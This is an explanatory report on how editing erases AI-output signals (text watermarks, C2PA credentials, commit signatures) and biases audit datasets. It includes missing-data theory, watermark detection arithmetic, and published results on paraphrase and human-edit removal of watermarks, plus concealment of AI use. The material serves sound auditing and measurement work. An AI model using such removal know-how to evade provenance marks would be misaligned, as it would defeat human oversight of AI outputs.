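# Selection bias when oversight signals survive only on unmodified AI outputs

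## Signals, edits and missing data: the background

Many records of what AI systems do depend on a mark attached to the output, such as a hidden watermark in a text, signed metadata in an image file, or a line in a software commit that names the coding tool. Anyone who finds the mark can count the output as AI-made. Editing often destroys the mark, so a dataset built by searching for marks mainly contains outputs that people left unedited. Statisticians call this selection bias, because the cases in the dataset differ systematically from the cases it is meant to represent.

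Suppose two branches of a pharmacy chain receive the same AI draft of a patient leaflet, which gives the wrong maximum dose for a painkiller. One branch pastes the draft into its template and prints it. At the other, a pharmacist dislikes the tone and rewrites every paragraph, but keeps the dose without checking it. A month later, an auditor runs a watermark detector over all the chain's leaflets to find out how often AI drafts introduce medical errors. The detector flags the pasted leaflet but misses the rewritten one, so the auditor presumes a human wrote it, even though it contains the same wrong dose from the AI draft.

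Current marking systems can lose their signal when someone modifies the output. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a text watermark that survives copying and pasting and may survive some editing. Heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can make the watermark undetectable. Image files carry signed metadata instead, which a format conversion or a screenshot can remove.

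A *signal* is any mark or record that lets someone later recognise an output as AI-made: a watermark, signed metadata, a commit signature or a planted phrase. An *unmodified output* is one that people use as the system produced it, like the pasted leaflet. An *edited output* is one that a person or another tool changed before or after use. The *survival probability* is the chance that a detector can still find an output's signal when someone looks for it. *Surviving records* are the outputs or incidents that are in a dataset because their signal was still detectable. A *generation log* is a record that the provider or the deploying organisation makes when the system produces an output, before anyone can edit it. In the pharmacy case, the log would list two drafts, but the detector finds only one.

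Such a log may not exist. The law firm Freshfields reports that internal logging is optional under the final version of the EU AI Act's code of practice on marking AI content. PLMJ, another law firm, says logging suits text better than fingerprinting does, but neither is enough on its own to meet the Act's requirements.

### Three ways for a record to go missing

Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) gave the statistics of missing data its modern form. It set out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the data to be missing. Before then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed that values went missing purely by chance.

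Textbooks now distinguish three cases of missing data. To state them for AI outputs, let R = 1 if an output's signal is still detectable, let H indicate whether the output is harmful, and let X be everything in the generation log about it, such as its length and date. The analyst knows X for every output but H only for those whose signal survives.

Data are *missing completely at random* if every output has the same probability of survival, meaning that P(R = 1 | H, X) is constant. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* uses the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. A similar loss can occur in Cursor, a code editor that tracks how much committed code its AI wrote. According to a reply in the forum thread *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, automated code formatting can break some of the signatures this tracking relies on. If the formatter breaks a random fifth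 of them, in secure and insecure code alike, the dataset shrinks by a fifth but the share of insecure code in it stays accurate, apart from sampling noise. The condition is easily violated, for example if only some teams run the formatter and those teams also write more careful code.

Data are *missing at random* if the survival probability varies only with variables the analyst has recorded: P(R = 1 | H, X) = P(R = 1 | X). Length is a plausible example, since Anthropic warns that a very short passage may contain too little text for a reliable signal. Suppose a detector catches 90% of long passages and 30% of short ones, and that among passages of equal length it misses harmful and harmless ones equally often. The raw dataset then has too few short passages. An analyst with a generation log can correct this by counting each detected short passage as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, passages and each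 detected long one as about 1.1.

Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the survival probability still depends on H after the analyst has accounted for X. In the pharmacy example, this would happen if the pharmacist rewrote the leaflet because they noticed the wrong dose. The error would then cause the loss of the watermark. The log records the leaflet's length, date and branch, but not whether the dose was wrong, and among leaflets that look alike in the log, the faulty ones lose their watermarks more often. Weighting by length or branch cannot correct this. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* suggests either gathering more data on why values go missing or recomputing the result under various assumptions about the unseen cases, which is called *sensitivity analysis*.

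The term "missing at random" sounds like pure chance but does not mean that, and several statisticians have called it a misnomer. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentioned "missing completely at random". Rubin paired "missing at random" with a separate condition, "observed at random", and the two together amount to "missing completely at random". It matters more here that nobody can test whether data are missing at random, as *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* notes. In the leaflet case, a test would have to compare error rates in surviving and lost leaflets, and nobody has the lost ones.

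A further problem is that Rubin's scheme starts from a list of units, some with missing values, and an auditor of AI outputs may not have one. Ordinary surveys usually do. When a household ignores a questionnaire, the survey office still has its address and can count the refusal. When an edit removes an output's watermark, the auditor's spreadsheet has no blank row for that output. Unless a generation log exists, the auditor cannot tell how many records are missing, let alone which kind of missingness applies.

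### Survivorship bias and Wald's aircraft

Survivorship bias is a familiar special case of this kind of selection bias. It arises when a dataset contains only the cases that some process did not remove, and removal is related to the thing under study. The standard example is the mathematician Abraham Wald's wartime work on aircraft damage.

In the popular story, American officers want to armour the parts of their bombers that return with the most bullet holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there do not return. The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found "very little" evidence for the best parts of this story. In his memoranda, which are highly technical, Wald never tells the military which parts to armour. He only remarks in the last one, after an example with hypothetical data, that such results can guide the placing of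 armour. The rest of the story has some support from W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, where Wald worked during the war. Wallis recalled decades later that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes.

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a posthumous reprint of eight memoranda from 1943, shows how to estimate the danger of a hit using data from planes that survived being hit. In one hypothetical example, 400 planes set out and 359 return with 202 hits in all. The engines took 39 of those hits and the fuselage took 78, so a reader of the raw counts would worry about the fuselage.

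Wald needed more than the holes in returning planes, so he also used the number of planes that took off. From that and the number that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, he calculated that a plane had an overall .85 chance of surviving a single hit. He also assumed that if no hits did any harm, they would fall in proportion to each part's exposed area. The engines make up 26.9% of the area but took only 19.3% of the observed hits, and the shortfall reflects planes that went down. The chance of surviving an engine hit is therefore .85 × .193/.269, or about .61, which leaves a .39 chance that the hit downs the plane. The same calculation for the fuselage gives a .05 chance.

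The calculation also needs assumptions, which Wald stated, such as that earlier hits do not make a plane more likely to succumb to the next one. For AI outputs, the generation log corresponds to the count of planes that took off. An auditor with a watermark detector but no log is like someone who inspects the planes that returned without knowing how many left.

### When the chance of survival is zero

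Wald's fifth memorandum describes a limit of the method. If a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in the first, the enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may be fatal. Returning planes look the same in both cases, so no number of them can show which is true. Wald's remedy was to get the distribution of hits from another source, either the known dispersion of the guns or a test that fires dummy bullets at a plane and records where they land.

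A group that has no chance of entering the dataset is called a *structural zero*. If rewriting always destroys the watermark, rewritten outputs are a structural zero, and a watermark search finds none of them. The auditor's surviving records would be the same whether all of the pharmacy chain's rewritten leaflets contained a wrong dose or none did.

Reweighting cannot correct for records that have no chance of surviving. It weights each surviving record by the inverse of its survival probability to represent similar records that were lost, so a record with a survival probability of 0.25 counts four times. When the probability is zero, there is no surviving record to weight, and the weight itself is undefined. Zhang (2018), in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample*, argues that when some units have no chance of inclusion, extending results to them can rest only on subjective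 belief. The same problem arises in most surveys, which, according to *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026), include a small fraction of "hardcore nonrespondents" who will effectively never answer.

An empty cell in a table can mean that a group could never appear, which is a structural zero, or that it is missing by chance. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, draw this distinction and show that the same table can fit both. More data will usually fill a chance gap eventually but won't fill a structural one, and telling the two apart takes background knowledge. If an audit of 500 marked texts finds no heavily edited ones, it would therefore be better to edit some marked texts and see whether the detector still responds than to collect 5,000. If the zero is structural, the options Zivich and colleagues give include narrowing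 the claim to the group that can appear and reporting a range instead of a single estimate.

A structural zero can occur even when the data are formally missing at random. According to Freshfields, the EU code requires watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and exempts shorter text. If a provider leaves all the shorter text unmarked, the loss depends only on length, which a generation log records. The log would then be enough to count the missing short texts, but not to determine how many of them did harm.

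### Generated, used, or still recognisable

Whether the absence of edited outputs is a defect depends on which population a statistic is meant to describe, and there are at least three. *Outputs as generated* are everything the system produced, including drafts people threw away. *Outputs as used* are what people published, sent or ran, edited or not. *Outputs still recognisably the AI's* are those that keep enough of the original for someone to attribute them to the system.

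In software, AI outputs as generated can differ greatly from outputs as used. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* describes a measurement that matches session records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with the code that developers later commit. The sessions are close to outputs as generated, and the commits are outputs as used. The measurement counts only matches in which Anthropic has high confidence. If developers have rewritten code so that more than 20% differs, Anthropic no longer treats it as recognisably Claude Code's. That rule is reasonable for a company that wants a cautious estimate of how much its tool contributes, but it would be awkward for a security team, because a developer can rename variables and restructure loops until 30% of a function differs and still leave a vulnerable database query unchanged.

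Surviving records do not match any of the three exactly. They are closest to the outputs that are still recognisable, but a screenshot of an untouched AI image lacks the original's metadata even though it looks the same.

One could object that a thoroughly rewritten text is no longer AI output, so a dataset without it is missing nothing. Germani and Spitale (2026) support this objection in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, where they argue that when an artist starts from an AI image and then edits it heavily or paints over it by hand, the result is neither purely AI-made nor purely human. Researchers also have no agreed definition of AI output. Geng and Poibeau (2025) collected several from the literature in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*. One covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a human essay after an AI proofread. Another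 covers only text that a language model generated.

Whether a heavily edited text should count as AI output depends on the question being asked. If a publisher is deciding who deserves credit, heavy rewriting is a good reason to name the human. But if a pharmacy auditor wants to know how often AI drafts introduce medical errors, a reworked leaflet should count when its wrong dose came from the draft. The editor may have added the error instead, but if a log keeps the original draft, the auditor can check whether the dose was already wrong.

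A missing signal is not evidence that a human wrote the text. Anthropic warns against that inference and lists several other reasons Claude's output might lack a detectable mark, such as coming from a model that predates marking. Readers can also wrongly attribute a text to Claude, because text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread can carry the watermark. Germani and Spitale worry that once marks are common, readers may start to take unmarked content for authentic.

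Software that judges a text's style cannot safely replace a missing signal. Geng and Poibeau had several language models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, then ran the results through a detector called Fast-DetectGPT. Scores varied widely between models. In one configuration, the detector gave Turing's own words a 33% chance of being machine-generated and gave all four of GPT-4o's versions a lower chance, between 19% and 28%. An auditor who assumes that a human wrote every unmarked leaflet makes a similar mistake, and blames the pharmacist for the AI's wrong dose.

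## How editing erases each kind of signal

How much editing a signal can survive depends on its kind. A text watermark weakens gradually as people change words, while signed metadata disappears all at once, sometimes even when the image itself is unchanged.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and drawing one at random. Often several tokens would work. For example, a leaflet can tell patients to "take" a tablet or to "swallow" it. An ordinary model settles such choices with a random number. A watermarking model computes the number from a secret key and the last few words, so the choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recompute the number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players move by successive digits of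 pi instead of rolling a die, so someone who knows pi could work out afterwards where the moves came from.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google has used in its Gemini products since then. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how it works. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. Each candidate gets a pseudorandom score, called a g-value, based on a key and the preceding tokens. The candidates then go through a knockout tournament in which the higher g-value advances, and the winner becomes the next token. Adding rounds strengthens the bias toward high g-values. The detector recomputes the g-value of every token in a text and takes the mean, which tends to be higher if the text is watermarked.

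The key can affect the text only where the model has a choice. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the only right next word is "Mathematica". Likewise, if the model is nearly certain of the maximum dose in the pharmacy leaflet, even wrongly, almost all of the watermark is in the wording around the number. A pharmacist who corrects only the number therefore leaves the watermark on a leaflet that is now right.

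Few people can run the detector, because Anthropic offers it in private preview to organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Each provider also has its own key, so an auditor covering both Claude and Gemini has to run two checks.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an older and simpler scheme, the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, put through a series of editing tests. Before each token, the key and the preceding token split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The model raises the scores of the green tokens, so it picks them more often than chance would. The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens G among the T tokens of the text, and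 computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the average for unmarked text. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text. With a threshold of 4, the detector would wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

With γ = 0.5, a 200-token passage from the leaflet would have about 100 green tokens if it were unmarked. This one has 150, so z = 50/√50, or about 7.1. The pharmacist then replaces 30% of the tokens at scattered places. Each replacement has only a 50% chance of being green. So does an unchanged token that follows a replacement, because each token's green list depends on the token before it. A mark therefore survives only if its own token and the preceding one are both unchanged, with a probability of about 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The excess falls from 50 green tokens to about 24.5, and z falls to about 3.5.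 The detector reports no watermark, although 70% of the tokens are still the AI's.

In an 800-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens, z starts at 14.1 and the same edit lowers it to 6.9, still well above the threshold. The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to the passage's length, while the noise grows only with the square root of the length.

These are averages, and individual texts vary around them. If each token's colour is an independent draw, the probability that such a 200-token passage stays above the threshold falls gradually as more tokens change, from about 97% when 10% of the tokens change to 70% at 20%, 27% at 30% and 6% at 40%.

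The damage also depends on how the edits are spread. If the pharmacist replaces one block of 60 tokens instead of 60 scattered ones, only one mark outside the block is lost, and z stays at about 4.9. Schemes that compute each list from more context are more fragile under scattered edits. With four preceding tokens, a mark survives only if five tokens in a row are unchanged. The probability of that is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so z drops to about 1.2. A variant called Unigram uses one fixed green list for the whole text, so an edit affects only the token it replaces, and z would stay at about 4.9. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders can reverse-engineer a fixed list more easily.

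A detector can also miss a watermark in unedited text when that text is pasted into a longer document. Suppose 150 of a document's 600 tokens are watermarked, and three quarters of those 150 are green. The watermarked tokens alone give z = 6.1, but the whole document gives only z = 3.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the WinMax detector for this case. It searches for the stretch of text with the highest z, and because it tries so many stretches, it needs its own threshold.

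The model's freedom to choose tokens matters most. By Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula, a detector needs T = z²(1 − γ)/(ε²γ) tokens if marked tokens are green a fraction ε more often than chance. In the leaflet passage ε is 0.5, and 64 unedited tokens are enough to reach z = 4 on average. If the model has so little choice that only 55% of its tokens are green, ε is 0.1 and the detector needs 1,600 tokens. After the 30% edit, those lengths grow about fourfold, to 267 and nearly 6,700. Short texts and code are therefore the first to drop out of a dataset that relies on watermarks.

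### Measured survival in prose

In the best-known early test with human editors, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to paraphrase watermarked answers to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length, with $100 gift certificates for the best. The students weakened the watermark more than two paraphrasing models did. Even so, the detector found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, because paraphrases tend to reuse fragments of the original that still carry the watermark. This result is often reassuring for long documents, but much less so for an email or a product review. The experiment also used a 2023 open model with settings that made the watermark extremely detectable.

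When a watermark is weaker, changing even a few words can make it much harder to detect. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, tested the Gumbel-max watermark, which OpenAI has implemented internally. They generated 400-token texts with a small model at a low temperature, which makes a model favor its most likely words. At a 1% false-positive rate, the usual test detected 87.8% of the unedited texts. Replacing a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms lowered detection to 64.7%. Replacing the 5% with the strongest marks lowered it to 30.2%, though an ordinary editor could not identify those tokens without the key.

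The usual watermark test sums the scores of all tokens, so every edited token adds noise. Li, Ruan and colleagues built a goodness-of-fit test, Tr-GoF, for texts that people have partly rewritten. It converts each token's score into a p-value, compares the distribution of those p-values with the uniform distribution expected from unmarked text, and finds where the two differ most. This can detect a few strongly marked tokens even when the average score has barely changed.

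The paper also derives a limit on what any test can detect. Suppose that a share of about n⁻ᵖ of the tokens in an n-token text keep their marks, and that the model typically leaves a probability of about n⁻ᵠ for words other than its most likely one. As n grows, no test can separate edited watermarked text from human text if q + 2p is above 1. Tr-GoF can whenever q + 2p is below 1, while tests that add up scores need q + p to be below 1/2. With q = 0.2, Tr-GoF works for p up to 0.4 and the sum-based tests only up to 0.3. For 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants, Tr-GoF needs 2.5% of the marks intact and the sum-based tests need 6.3%.

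The gain from Tr-GoF depends on how much choice the model had at each token. At the lowest temperature tested in the paper, with 400 unedited tokens, the best version of Tr-GoF missed about 30% of watermarked texts, while the usual tests missed about 60%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly all the tests needed only about 50 tokens to reduce misses to 1%, and Tr-GoF had no clear advantage. On popular poems recited by a model, Tr-GoF tolerated random substitution of 39.5% of the tokens, compared with 38.0% for the standard sum. A better detector would recover some lightly edited outputs, but heavily edited ones would still be missing.

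Some published robustness figures look better than an auditor's results would. *ByteMark* (2026) reports that green-list and SynthID watermarks kept an AUC above 0.95 after random deletion of 15% of words or insertion of a similar share of random tokens. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But an auditor has to compare each text with a fixed threshold, and *ByteMark* warns that detection at the threshold set on clean text can be low even when the AUC is high. After the 30% edit, for example, the leaflet passage would outscore an unmarked text about 99% of the time but pass the threshold of 4 only 27% of the time.

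Many watermarked texts score below the detection threshold before anyone edits them. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source SynthID-Text on two open models with 500 question prompts, using the configuration that preserves the quality of each response but gives a weaker signal. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 39% of unedited prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. They scored texts by a plain average, and the trained detector included in the open-source release might do better. In a smaller test, with 30 texts for each method, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) found that detectors missed 70% of green-list texts, 83% of Unigram texts and 80% of SynthID texts before any editing. Neither test measures the watermarks in Claude or Gemini, whose settings the companies have not disclosed.

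Paraphrasing by another model weakens watermark detection far more than light editing does. Tamim and Khan had a small language model rewrite their texts and kept only the versions close in meaning to the original. For texts they had originally detected, the detectors missed all 141 paraphrases of green-list and Unigram texts and 58 of 59 paraphrases of SynthID texts. These 200 paraphrases came from only 20 original texts, so the exact rates are not very reliable, but larger tests show the same pattern. Tamim and Khan cite a benchmark of ten watermarks in which a single rewrite by ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for all ten.

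Translation can remove a watermark or add one. When Claude translates a leaflet that a pharmacist wrote, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word. A search for that watermark could therefore flag the pharmacist's dosing mistake and miss a mistake Claude made in a draft that another tool translated.

Some watermarks also carry a message, such as an identifier for the model version, and the message is more fragile than the watermark itself. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested several watermarks with a 32-bit message and found that after edits to 10% of the words, the detector almost never recovered the whole message. All 32 bits have to be right, so if each bit independently had a 90% chance of being read correctly, the full message would be recovered only about 3% of the time. Light editing could therefore leave an auditor able to tell that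 a text is AI-made but not which model version made it. This doesn't apply to the published SynthID-Text, which carries no message.

### Measuring how much of the watermark is left

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that a detector cannot use green-list watermarks to estimate what share of a text's marks is intact. Such an estimate, rather than a yes or no, would help an auditor sort surviving records by how heavily people had edited them.

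The detector records only whether each token is green or red, and the overall share of green tokens depends on both how many marks are intact and how much choice the model had. Suppose unmarked tokens are green half the time (γ = 0.5) and 60% of the tokens in a leaflet are green. Perhaps 40% of the marks are intact and the model had enough choice that marked tokens are green 75% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6). Or perhaps 80% are intact and the model had so little choice that marked tokens are green only 62.5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.6). The auditor does not know how much choice the model had, so they cannot tell these cases apart, and a longer text would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

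The Gumbel-max watermark avoids the problem because it gives each token a score anywhere between 0 and 1. Scores for unmarked tokens are spread evenly over that range, while marked tokens almost never score close to 0, so the lowest scores come almost entirely from edited or human-written tokens. About 1% of unmarked tokens score below 0.01. If only 0.4% of the tokens in a large sample do, then roughly 40% of the sample is unmarked and 60% of the marks are intact.

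This simple estimate is unstable because so few tokens score that low. Li, Wen and colleagues improve it by using the whole range of scores and learning how marked tokens typically score from a comparable open model. In tests with a small model, their best estimator was off by an average of 0.4 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and 3.9 points at 0.7. Its average error was about 0.1 points after random substitutions, but 6.6 points after deletions.

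The estimate gives the share of marks still intact, which is lower than the share of the AI's words that remain, because one changed token can spoil several marks. The method also assumes that edits are spread fairly evenly over the text, which isn't true if an editor rewrites every opening paragraph and leaves the rest alone. The estimate is still more informative than a yes-or-no verdict, which would count both a leaflet with 60% of its marks intact and one with 95% as detected, even though people had changed the first much more.

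### Code

A model has much less freedom when writing code than when writing prose. Anthropic does not apply the watermark where a different token would break the program, but the watermark can still affect arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments.

Nemecek and colleagues tested watermark detection in code on 364 programming problems, with ten solutions to each. The AUC was close to chance, at 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other, while prose from the same models reached 0.78 and 0.82. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could distinguish them. Short samples also made detection harder, and on one of the models fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens. Watermarks in longer programs might be easier to detect, but the experiment had too few of them to show it.

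Most code snippets have no usable watermark even before editing, so editing is not the main cause of signal loss in code. The records that exist usually depend on something other than a watermark, such as a commit signature.

### Images

Images have more room for a watermark than text does, because a picture contains far more data than a paragraph. Google and OpenAI put SynthID watermarks on the images their models generate, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). Public experiments mostly test research designs, many of which hide a pattern in the random noise that an image generator starts from. The detector estimates that noise from the finished picture and looks for the pattern.

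Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, tested eight such designs against prompt-based editing, in which a user types a request and a model redraws the picture. None of the edits targeted the watermark. Lee and Cho combined the eight watermarks with five editors and four editing strengths, and tested each of the 160 combinations with 100 image captions and five kinds of edit, such as swapping an object or changing the style. The detectors had a target false-positive rate of 1%.

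At the main settings, detection of the Tree-Ring watermark fell to between 63% and 80%, depending on the editor. Detection of the other seven watermarks stayed between 98.6% and 100%. Lee and Cho then applied seven further distortions, one at a time, to the edited images, including JPEG compression, blur and brightness changes. Average detection of Tree-Ring dropped to between 36% and 47%. For ZoDiac and PRC, which had been detected almost perfectly before, the average fell to between 80% and 93%, while four others stayed above 99%.

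Repeated edits weakened the signals even where detection rates did not change. After five successive edits, detection of Tree-Ring had fallen from 98% to 6%, while five designs were still detected 100% of the time. Lee and Cho also measured the gap, in standard deviations, between the scores of marked and unmarked images. After the first edit, the six designs for which this gap was informative kept only 56% to 70% of it. A watermark with a wide gap can lose that much without falling below the detection threshold, just as the 800-token passage stayed above 4 after losing half its excess.

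Two of the eight designs are Lee and Cho's own. SynthID is not among the eight, so the results do not show how Google's or OpenAI's images would fare. They do show that the choice of watermark can determine which edited pictures an audit finds. If one generator used Tree-Ring and another used one of the sturdier designs, a search of edited and compressed images would find fewer than half of the first generator's pictures and nearly all of the second's, even if people edited both the same way.

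### Signed metadata

When Claude produces a supported image file, such as a .png, .jpg or .svg, it attaches a cryptographically signed note that records that Claude made or processed the file. The note is called a Content Credential and follows C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Makers of cameras and photo-editing software also use this standard. Any C2PA-aware tool can read the note without a secret key, so a credential is much easier to check than a watermark.

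The note is also much easier to lose because it is stored in the file's metadata, not in the picture itself. A format conversion, a screenshot or a re-save in a program that drops metadata can remove it entirely, leaving no trace for a better detector to find. The note is no more likely to survive in a large image than in a small one.

Whether an image keeps its C2PA credential depends on how the file was handled, and may have little to do with how much the image was edited. Suppose one pharmacy branch takes a screenshot of an AI diagram and puts it into a leaflet unchanged, while another recolours the diagram in software that preserves the credential. A search for credentials would find the recoloured diagram and miss the unchanged one.

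Nemecek and colleagues point out that a file's text watermark and signed metadata can conflict after someone edits the file. A paragraph copied out of a document keeps its watermark but loses the document's metadata. If a person replaces all the text and the software keeps the metadata, the watermark is gone but the metadata still indicates that an AI was involved.

### Gradual and all-or-nothing loss

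If a signal survived only on unmodified outputs, its survival probability would be 1 for untouched outputs and 0 for edited ones. No signal discussed here fits this limiting case exactly. Watermarks in long prose often survive light editing, and many short passages have no detectable watermark even when unedited. Images can also lose their credentials without being edited. To correct a count, an analyst therefore needs survival probabilities for particular lengths, content types and kinds of edit, because simply dividing outputs into edited and unedited would misclassify many records.

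An editor can remove a commit signature or a planted phrase by changing the line that contains it. Planted phrases are phrases that people hide in a document so that an AI's output will repeat them. Both signals come closer to the limiting case, in which a signal survives only on unmodified outputs.

| Signal | Edits it often survives | Edits it often does not survive | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
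| Text watermark in long prose | Copying and pasting, scattered word changes, rewriting of one section | Full rewriting, paraphrase by another model, translation by another tool | Gradually, until the score falls below the threshold |
| Text watermark in short passages or code | Copying, if the watermark was detectable at all | Even small changes | Gradually, but often undetectable from the start |
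| Message inside a text watermark | Copying and pasting | Changes to about 10% of the words | Bit by bit, though one wrong bit spoils the message |
| Image watermark | Prompt-based edits, for most designs tested | Repeated edits or added distortions, for the weaker designs | Gradually, at a rate that depends on the design |
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Edits in software that preserves the credential | Format conversion, re-saving without metadata, screenshots | All or nothing |
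| Commit signature | Code changes that leave the signature alone | Removal or rewriting of the signature | All or nothing |
| Planted phrase | Changes elsewhere in the text | Deletion or rewording of the phrase | All or nothing |

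## Who edits AI outputs, and why it matters for the records

Whether the loss of a signal biases a dataset depends on why outputs are edited. Edits fall into four main types. In *repair*, someone edits because the output is bad, as when a pharmacist corrects a wrong dose. In *concealment*, someone edits to hide that they used AI, often because a rule forbids it. In *routine adaptation*, someone fits an acceptable output to a house style, a layout or another language. In *automatic processing*, software changes the output without anyone choosing to edit it, for example when it converts a file. All four can destroy the same watermark, but they differ in whether harmful outputs lose it more often than harmless ones.

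### Repair

When people edit outputs to repair faults, editing depends directly on harm, so the data are usually missing not at random. The exception is when a log records the fault before anyone edits. In a pilot at a Californian health system, doctors rated 356 AI-drafted notes for errors, and 5.3% of the drafts had one that could do serious harm if left in (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). If every draft had such a rating, and editing depended only on the rating, the data would be missing at random.

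An editor who corrects a wrong dose in an AI-drafted leaflet turns a harmful output into a harmless one. The direction of any bias therefore depends on whether a statistic describes outputs as the AI generated them or as people used them.

Many changes to AI-written code are repairs. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects in early 2025. Maintainers merged 475 of them, 261 as submitted and 214 (45.1% of those merged) after further changes. Bug fixes were the most common kind of change, appearing in 47.7% of the revised requests, followed by documentation (29.0%), refactoring, which restructures code without altering what it does (27.1%), and style (23.4%). In one request, the agent's code only issued a warning when a file operation failed,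 and the revised code stopped the program instead.

The bug fixes are the clearest cases of repair, and they affected 102 requests, or about a fifth of those merged. The percentages for all ten categories add up to about 200%, so the average revised request had two kinds of change, and an analyst could not assign each request a single reason. Among comparable human-written requests, 41.5% also changed before merging. The difference was not statistically significant, so revision is not a sign that the AI's code was unusually bad. The 45.1% revision rate for AI requests also counts any later commit, including further work by the agent itself. Claude co-authored commits in 41.1% of the revised requests.

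Watanabe and colleagues could observe edited outputs because they searched pull request descriptions for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code", and changing the code doesn't change the description. If the signal had been in the code, some of the 214 revised requests might have dropped out of the study. The study still excludes requests whose authors had deleted the phrase.

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and they edit these drafts too. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edits from 200 edited notes. Orders for tests and procedures featured in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and language style in only 7.2%. Some edits add detail to a correct statement, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Checking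 the notes can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of the field, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition. Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

Even careful professionals miss many errors. Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) ran a simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors handled 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*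 adds that at least 13 doctors missed each error and only one dealt with all four.

If at least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent the draft untouched, at least four edited the draft and left the error in. So more than a third of the edited versions of each flawed draft were still wrong. If every edit destroyed the signal, an auditor's dataset would omit these messages as well as the successful corrections.

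The experiment cannot show how strongly editing depended on harm unless we also know how often the doctors edited the 14 sound drafts. If they left 40% of those unedited too, the signal would have survived about equally often on flawed and sound drafts, even though some doctors were correcting errors.

Doctors may also behave differently in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots adopted few of the AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reported a 19.4% usage rate for such drafts at a large New York health system. A doctor who discards a bad draft and writes a new reply avoids the error without producing an edited output.

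### Concealment

The effect of concealment depends on which harm a dataset counts. Suppose a university wants to count essays that students wrote with AI against the rules. Those students have the most reason to remove the signal, so the data are missing not at random. A provider's log might record a request for an essay, but not whether the university allowed it. If every rule-breaker removed the signal, the count of forbidden essays would be a structural zero.

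If the dataset counts something else, such as wrong doses, concealment biases the error rate only if hidden and open work have different error rates. Concealment could also change which tasks are in the dataset. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites research that people conceal AI use more often in high-stakes and sensitive tasks.

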